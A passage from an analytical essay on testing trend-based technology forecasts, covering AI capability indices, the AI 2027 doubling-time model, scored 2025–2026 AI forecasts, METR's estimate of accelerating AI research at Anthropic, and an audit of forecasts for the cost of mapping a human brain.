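A time horizon depends on one collection of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, including ones that no single model has taken in full. Epoch AI built a smaller index for mathematics in a similar way, using this formula:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

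Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together to fit the recorded answers as closely as possible. A forecaster can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never given the same questions, as long as other models share questions with both.

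The formula also explains a common forecasting mistake. Suppose models score 2% on a benchmark this year and 10% next year. Someone who extends the score in a straight line expects 18% and then 26%. If ability rises steadily instead, the next two scores are 38% and 77%. Scores rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%, even though ability improves at a constant rate.

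The index's units have no natural meaning. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scaled all other scores from those two. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November 2026, which was above the trend and five points above the old record. A gain of that size takes about four months at the usual rate, but they caution that it is one data point.

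Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curve best predicts such measures. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity, to the early part of each record and scored them on models released later. On the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a constant rate of improvement predicted poorly. Two separate lines predicted best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

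Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test does not show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. A fourth measure, built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained for it. The other three rest mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and training by trial and error works best.

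### AI 2027 and its shrinking doubling times

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. In one version of their timeline model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The table compares that version with two steady trends, starting from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026.

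| Task an AI completes half the time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 2030 | 2028 | 2027 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 2033 | 2030 | 2028 |

In the last column, the time horizon becomes infinite in the middle of 2029, after ten times the length of the first doubling. That date depends only on the length of the first doubling and the 10% by which each doubling shrinks, so an AI that started at one minute would get there on the same day as one that started at 12 hours. This is a serious objection to the formula, because the forecast should depend on what AI can do today. The formula also makes the end point look unimportant. Moving it from a month to a career delays the forecast by only 16 months if the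 doublings shrink, compared with five years if each doubling takes seven months and three years if each takes four.

One reason to expect some shrinking is that AI that helps with AI research should speed it up. Another is that the difference in skill between a one-year task and a two-year task may be smaller than the difference between a one-minute task and a two-minute one. Neither argument shows that the figure should be 10%.

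In December 2025 the forecasters published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Actual progress has been closer to the original scenario. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites the forecasters' own review, which found that the world had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The article also notes that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year, and that their median was later.

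The harshest recent critic is the writer Ramez Naam. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task their own staff can hand to AI. At an 80% success rate, an extrapolation of METR's chart gave tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* forecast gave tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

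A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the figure for real work doubled every four months, as the benchmark does, it would trail by about 20 months, a delay that would weaken a forecast but not invalidate it. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026, so the delay may be getting longer. But four months is a short record, and the slow growth may partly reflect staff handing over harder or messier tasks as their tools improve.

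### How 18 months of forecasts turned out

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored forecasts made since early 2025, including his own. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

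| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | passed in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
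| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

People publishing at the leading AI conferences made the largest error in the table, about 28 years (last row). They answered in December 2024, less than two years before OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had put the chance of an AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

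He gives two reasons for his missed forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one. The new rate continued. When extrapolating benchmark scores, he also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, although it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

If AI as a whole speeds up, forecasts about mathematics, code and revenue all fail together, so the five failures are closer to one error than to five separate ones. Todd and most other forecasters were right, however, to expect little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

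Forecasts in an earlier survey also turned out well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was 60% against an actual 72.6% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 62% against 82% on the hacking benchmark Cybench. All three forecasts were too low, but the errors were far smaller than those for 2026.

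Extending the recent trend, in the right units, would have produced better forecasts than most of the experts Todd scored. This supports short extrapolations of measured ability but gives much less support to long ones, since 18 months covers only about four or five doublings of the time horizon.

### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

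The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. In the date formula, a wait of ten years at the old rate becomes:

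- 9.1 years at 1.1 times the old rate
- 7.1 years at 1.4 times
- 5.3 years at 1.9 times
- 3.4 years at 2.9 times

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the case.

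A one-time jump in capability could look like faster progress. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, was well ahead of earlier models. Todd suggested at the time, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that this lead might be a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not repeat. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), later redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos in *dprkay's Shortform*. The best fit still included a steeper line as well as the jump, with about 1.6 times the earlier slope, which is a weaker acceleration than METR's.

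OpenAI's data point the same way. The company published a measure of how well 13 of its models predict text from its own code before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the error had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Nobody knows how much more capable a given fall in error makes a model, so this does not show that AI is improving seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out everything models learn in the later stage of training, where they practise solving problems. The record is also short, and the acceleration comes near its end.

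Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz puts the finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

### A line with no agreed end

A forecaster who uses any of these trends to predict when superintelligence will arrive has to specify what level counts as superintelligence. Bostrom's definition, which requires beating the best human brains in practically every field, doesn't correspond to a level on either scale.

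The time horizon is the first measure to reach its limit, because METR measures a task by how long a person takes to finish it and so can't assign a length to a task that no person could finish. An AI with a time horizon of 80,000 hours could do a career's worth of the kind of work METR tests, but it might be superhuman in software and mediocre at choosing what to build. A forecaster can calculate when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will pass 200, but no one has shown what a model with that score could do.

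The kind of task a trend measures matters as much as the level models reach on it. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Superintelligence would need these abilities, and a trend fitted to checkable tasks does not predict when models will have them.

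A forecast with a narrower end point is easier to defend. Todd extends Anthropic's estimates of the share of its AI research that Claude leads, and expects Claude to lead most of that research by the middle of 2027 and perhaps nearly all of it by the end of that year. The estimates rely on Anthropic's own ratings, and leading research at one company falls far short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. But by the end of 2027 people will be able to check Todd's forecast against the same measure.

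## Testing a trend forecast before relying on it

People will know by early 2028 whether Todd's forecast about Claude was right, but they will have acted on a forecast for 2050 long before they can check it. Forecasters therefore have to test such a distant forecast against what is already known.

### A checking procedure

1. Write down what the trend measures and how more of it would bring about the technology. Mark which points are measurements and which are estimates. Charts of machining accuracy approached the size of atoms roughly on time, but accuracy was the wrong quantity for predicting assemblers.
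2. Hindcast the method on the trend's own record. A close fit to old data proves little, and Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts had squared errors about twice as large as their simplest model predicted.
3. Fit several curve shapes. In Sandberg's emulation model, switching from S-curves to exponentials moved the median date by 51 years.
4. Give the growth rate and the requirement as ranges with probabilities, and calculate the date many times with values drawn from both. Single best guesses hide how far the two errors can add up.
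5. List everything else the technology needs, date each item, and take the latest date in each draw. Researchers had enough computing to emulate a worm decades ago, and they still lack the data.
6. Work out which limits the trend would meet on the way, and how much money, labour and energy it would use. A trend that depends on tripling budgets ends when the budgets stop tripling.
7. Name something that people could observe within a few years and that would show the forecast to be wrong. Without this, a forecaster can explain away almost any result.

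### What past scoring shows

Experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right, but people who predict human-level AI almost never do. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined how such predictions turn out, starting with 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

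The experts often disagreed by 50 years. Of their 62 predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. The predictions fit poorly with the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictors expected it within five years of the end of their likely lifespan.

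Most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so the study measured agreement more than accuracy. It showed that many of the experts had to be wrong and found no sign that expertise helped.

The results also depend on how people read vague statements. Armstrong's method counts "within 100 years" as a prediction of 50 years. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, instead records when each person implied that AI would be more likely than not, which moved the median from 2030 to 2037. AI Impacts also found that surveys gave dates roughly ten years later than public statements by similar people. Using published forecasts to learn what a field thinks will therefore tend to give dates that are too early.

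Armstrong and Sotala's most useful distinction for trend forecasts is between grind and insight. Grind is progress through steady work and money, as in Moore's law, and people predict it fairly well. Insight is progress that needs a new idea. Their example was solving the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians seldom tried to predict when that would happen. A forecast that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed assumes that only grind remains. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often gave no argument for this assumption.

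Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to score, because in 1999 he made detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, two groups of volunteers rated 172 of his statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Another group later rated 105 of his statements about 2019, and Slashdot reports the results.

| Who rated the predictions | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
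|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 94% (102 of 108) or 86% (127 of 147) | not comparable |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Part of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from how they counted. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Counting that as two predictions gives one miss and one easy hit. Readers of the assessment also disagreed about whether a product is "common" once shops sell it, and whether a chip with several processors counts as several computers. Kurzweil had an obvious interest in the generous answers, though some volunteers may not have known about the latest products.

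The percentages don't show whether Kurzweil was better than other forecasters. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told raters to ignore how trivial a statement was, so a prediction that people will breathe oxygen would count as true. Armstrong, who ran the 2009 assessment, thought even 30% was much better than chance because many statements were specific, but he had no other forecaster's predictions to compare them with. The drop in accuracy between the 2009 and 2019 predictions is more informative, because it suggests that doubling the horizon made the predictions considerably worse, although different people rated the two sets.

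One reader noticed that Kurzweil's predictions were more accurate for software than for hardware and biology. For example, he expected computers to use carbon nanotubes by 2019, but they still used silicon. Although his best trend data were on hardware, a good curve for computing per dollar did not show which hardware would continue the trend.

None of this shows how often a steady trend breaks. The closest thing to a count comes from Farmer and Lafond, who dropped 13 of 66 technologies, about one in five, because their records showed no significant improvement. That figure counts technologies that failed to improve reliably, not trends that ran smoothly and then stopped. Trends can also break upwards, as Todd found when he scored recent AI forecasts.

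### Would the trend have survived a different history?

If nobody knows what causes a trend, refitting the same points won't reveal it. Armstrong proposed another way to test such trends in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*. The forecaster imagines changing something in the past that the model ignores, then looks for either of two results:

- the trend changes, and with it the forecast, but the technology still arrives when it would have
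- the trend stays the same, but the technology arrives much earlier or later

If either seems plausible, the trend is a poor guide to the technology.

Armstrong tried this on a model by Robin Hanson, which treats the arrival of human brains, hunting, farming and industry as jumps in the growth rate. The model predicts another jump about three centuries after the industrial revolution, probably caused by AI or brain emulation. A worse climate could have delayed farming by thousands of years, which would change the model's dates without making brains harder to scan. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and slice, so emulation could have come decades earlier with the same economic history.

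Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has the same weakness, since it covers the whole history of life and one asteroid could shift the curve. Moore's law did much better, because Armstrong could not find a small change, such as Intel going bankrupt early on, that would clearly have stopped it. It seemed to depend only on a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe.

Armstrong had supposed that ancient Greece could have industrialised, but readers raised several good objections. One pointed out that useful steam engines needed cheap coal and iron that could hold pressure. An alternative history can be easy to imagine and still be impossible. Another reader argued that moving industry back 2,000 years would shorten a gap of about 12,000 years to 10,000, which might shift Hanson's forecast by only a decade.

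Others thought Armstrong had tested Kurzweil's model against asteroid impacts but given Moore's law an easier test. He replied that Kurzweil's data already include mass extinctions, so the model should survive a few more. He said the equivalent test for Moore's law is a recession, and it had survived several. Another suggestion was that Moore's law held because chip makers used it as a plan. That can't be the whole explanation, because they could then have planned for a doubling every month.

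The test is subjective, as Armstrong admits. It is useful because it shifts the argument from whether a curve looks convincing to questions about coal, iron or brain tissue, where evidence exists. Passing the test is weak evidence that a trend will continue. Processor clock speeds would probably have passed it in 2000, but they stopped rising a few years later because transistors leaked current.

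### An audit: the cost of mapping a neuron

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, describes the cost of mapping one neuron as falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards about $1 by 2030. That is a live forecast, and it gives a decade time of:

44 / log10(16,000) = 10.5 years

At $1 for each of the human brain's 86 billion neurons, a complete wiring map would cost $86 billion in 2030. For the map to cost $1 billion, the price has to fall another 86-fold:

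10.5 × log10(86) = 20 years

That gives 2050. With a decade time of 5 years the date would be 2040, and with 15 years it would be 2059.

Problems appear at the first step of the procedure. Zanichelli and colleagues built their cost curve from estimates for three projects (a worm, a fly and a zebrafish larva) plus experts' views of current costs. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) puts the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the worm, $214 for the fly, $100 for the zebrafish larva and $1,000 for rodents. Nobody has mapped neurons for $1 each, and the $1 point comes from a budget for a future mouse project that would need very little proofreading.

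Without the $1 point, the price fell 165-fold between 1986 and 2025:

39 / log10(165) = 17.6 years

The projected point shortens the time the price takes to fall tenfold from 17.6 years to 10.5. To get from $100 to $1 in five years, the price would have to fall tenfold every 2.5 years, seven times as fast as it has so far.

The animals also differ: a human brain has almost 50 times as much tissue per neuron as a fly's nervous system, and more tissue takes microscopes longer to image. A trend line from worms to people therefore combines technical progress with a change in the animal being imaged.

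In a hindcast using only the worm in 1986 and the fly in 2024, a forecaster would have predicted about $190 per neuron for 2025, nearly twice the zebrafish price and about a fifth of the rodent price. The choice of animal affects the price far more than a year of progress does, and three projects are too few for a better test.

The data points are also too few to show which curve the price follows. Schons describes a long pause after the worm map, with big improvements only in the 2010s. If the price stayed at $16,500 per neuron until 2010 and then fell steadily to $100, it fell tenfold every 6.8 years, and at that rate a human map would cost $1 billion in about 2052. If the price instead levels off at 10 cents per neuron, the map will never cost less than $8.6 billion.

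The next table combines different rates with different starting prices and gives the year when a human map would cost $1 billion.

| Starting price per neuron | Decade time 5 years | 10.5 years | 15 years | 17.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 in 2030 (projected) | 2040 | 2050 | 2059 | 2064 |
| $100 in 2025 (zebrafish) | 2045 | 2066 | 2084 | 2094 |
| $1,000 in 2025 (rodent) | 2050 | 2077 | 2099 | 2112 |

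With equal weight on all 12 dates, the median is about 2065, and a third of them are 2050 or earlier. Equal weights are arbitrary, and a forecaster with reason to favor some dates should change them. The requirement is also uncertain, since a government might pay $10 billion, which would bring each date forward by one decade time.

An emulation requires recordings of neural activity as well as a wiring map. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts the growth in data collection at roughly fivefold per decade, or tenfold every 14.3 years. At that rate, recording every neuron in a human brain would become possible around 2110, rather than in 2081, the date implied by the two data points used earlier. Because an emulation has to wait for whichever ingredient arrives last, the price of the map hardly affects its date unless researchers learn to infer a neuron's activity from its structure.

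### Limits, inputs and new methods

No law of physics rules out a $1 billion map of the human brain, but the amount of equipment required is daunting. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 microscopes at present speeds. A $1 billion budget would allow $20,000 for each microscope and leave nothing for staff. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calculates that, with one method, $100 million worth of microscopes could image a mouse brain in 3.75 years and a human brain in about 9,000. At that rate, imaging a human brain in ten years would take about $90 billion worth of microscopes, more than the whole map is forecast to cost in 2030.

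Storage is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a human map to fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. Even spending the entire $1 billion on storage would allow only 50 cents per terabyte. The best compression they report, 128-fold, would raise this to a more manageable $64.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that proofreading a human brain would take about 300 billion hours of labour at the speed experts managed on a small piece of human cortex. PATHFINDER, Google's tracing system, would cut the cost of proofreading to about $200 billion, still more than twice the projected price of the whole map.

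Defenders of the $1 figure can reply that new methods have broken the old trend. They have a good case for mice. E11 Bio (2024) breaks down the cost of a mouse map made with electron microscopes:

| Stage | Cost | With proofreading 84 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Aligning images and tracing neurons | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Proofreading | $7 billion to $21 billion | $0.08 billion to $0.25 billion |
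| Total | $8.1 billion to $22.1 billion | $1.2 billion to $1.35 billion |

An 84-fold gain in proofreading makes the whole map only 7 to 16 times cheaper. Even if proofreading were free, which E11 Bio hopes to achieve with its protein barcodes, the other stages would cost about $16 per mouse neuron. Those stages have to get cheaper too, and there are signs that they are. Schons reports that processing a mouse brain scan on 1,000 graphics chips would have taken 226 years in 2022 and would now take one or two. One group matched the speed of new electron microscopes with refurbished ones at a tenth of the price.

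The $1 figure also spreads the cost of equipment over several maps. Schons budgets $150 million to $250 million for setup and $30 million to $90 million for each mouse brain. The first map would therefore cost about $2.60 to $4.90 per neuron, and only later ones would cost around $1.

If the new methods work, they also undermine the forecast for 2050. Its decade time of 10.5 years averages decades of slow progress with one sudden improvement, so it doesn't match the rate of progress under either the old methods or the new ones. Armstrong's test points to the same problem. If image recognition had matured ten years later, mapping would probably have stayed expensive for longer, and forecasters could not have predicted the delay from the cost curve. A forecaster who believes in the break should start a new trend with the first measured prices and state that its rate is still unknown.

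Prices that could test these forecasts may be available soon. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health launched a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain, or roughly 2.3 million neurons, by 2028. If the price per neuron fell steadily from $100 in 2025 to $1 in 2030, it would pass $10 around the end of 2027. If nobody has mapped and proofread a piece of mouse brain that large for $10 per neuron (about $23 million) by the end of 2028, the price is behind the $1 forecast. If somebody has, a tenfold fall every 17.6 years is far too slow for mice, because at that rate the price would not fall from $1,000 to $10 until 2060.

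### How to word the forecast

"Human connectome for $1 billion by 2050" leaves out nearly everything that the audit found. A better version is longer:

If automated proofreading works across a whole mouse brain, and imaging and tracing also get much cheaper, repeat maps of mouse brains could cost about $1 per neuron in the early 2030s. At that price, a human map would cost about $86 billion, or roughly twice that if cost depends on tissue volume instead. Starting from $86 billion in 2030, the cost would reach $1 billion between 2040 and 2064, depending on a rate of decline that nobody has yet measured. If the new methods do not scale up, the prices paid so far suggest that the cost would not reach $1 billion until the 2090s or later. These dates are for a wiring map, and an emulation would also need recordings and rules for how neurons behave.
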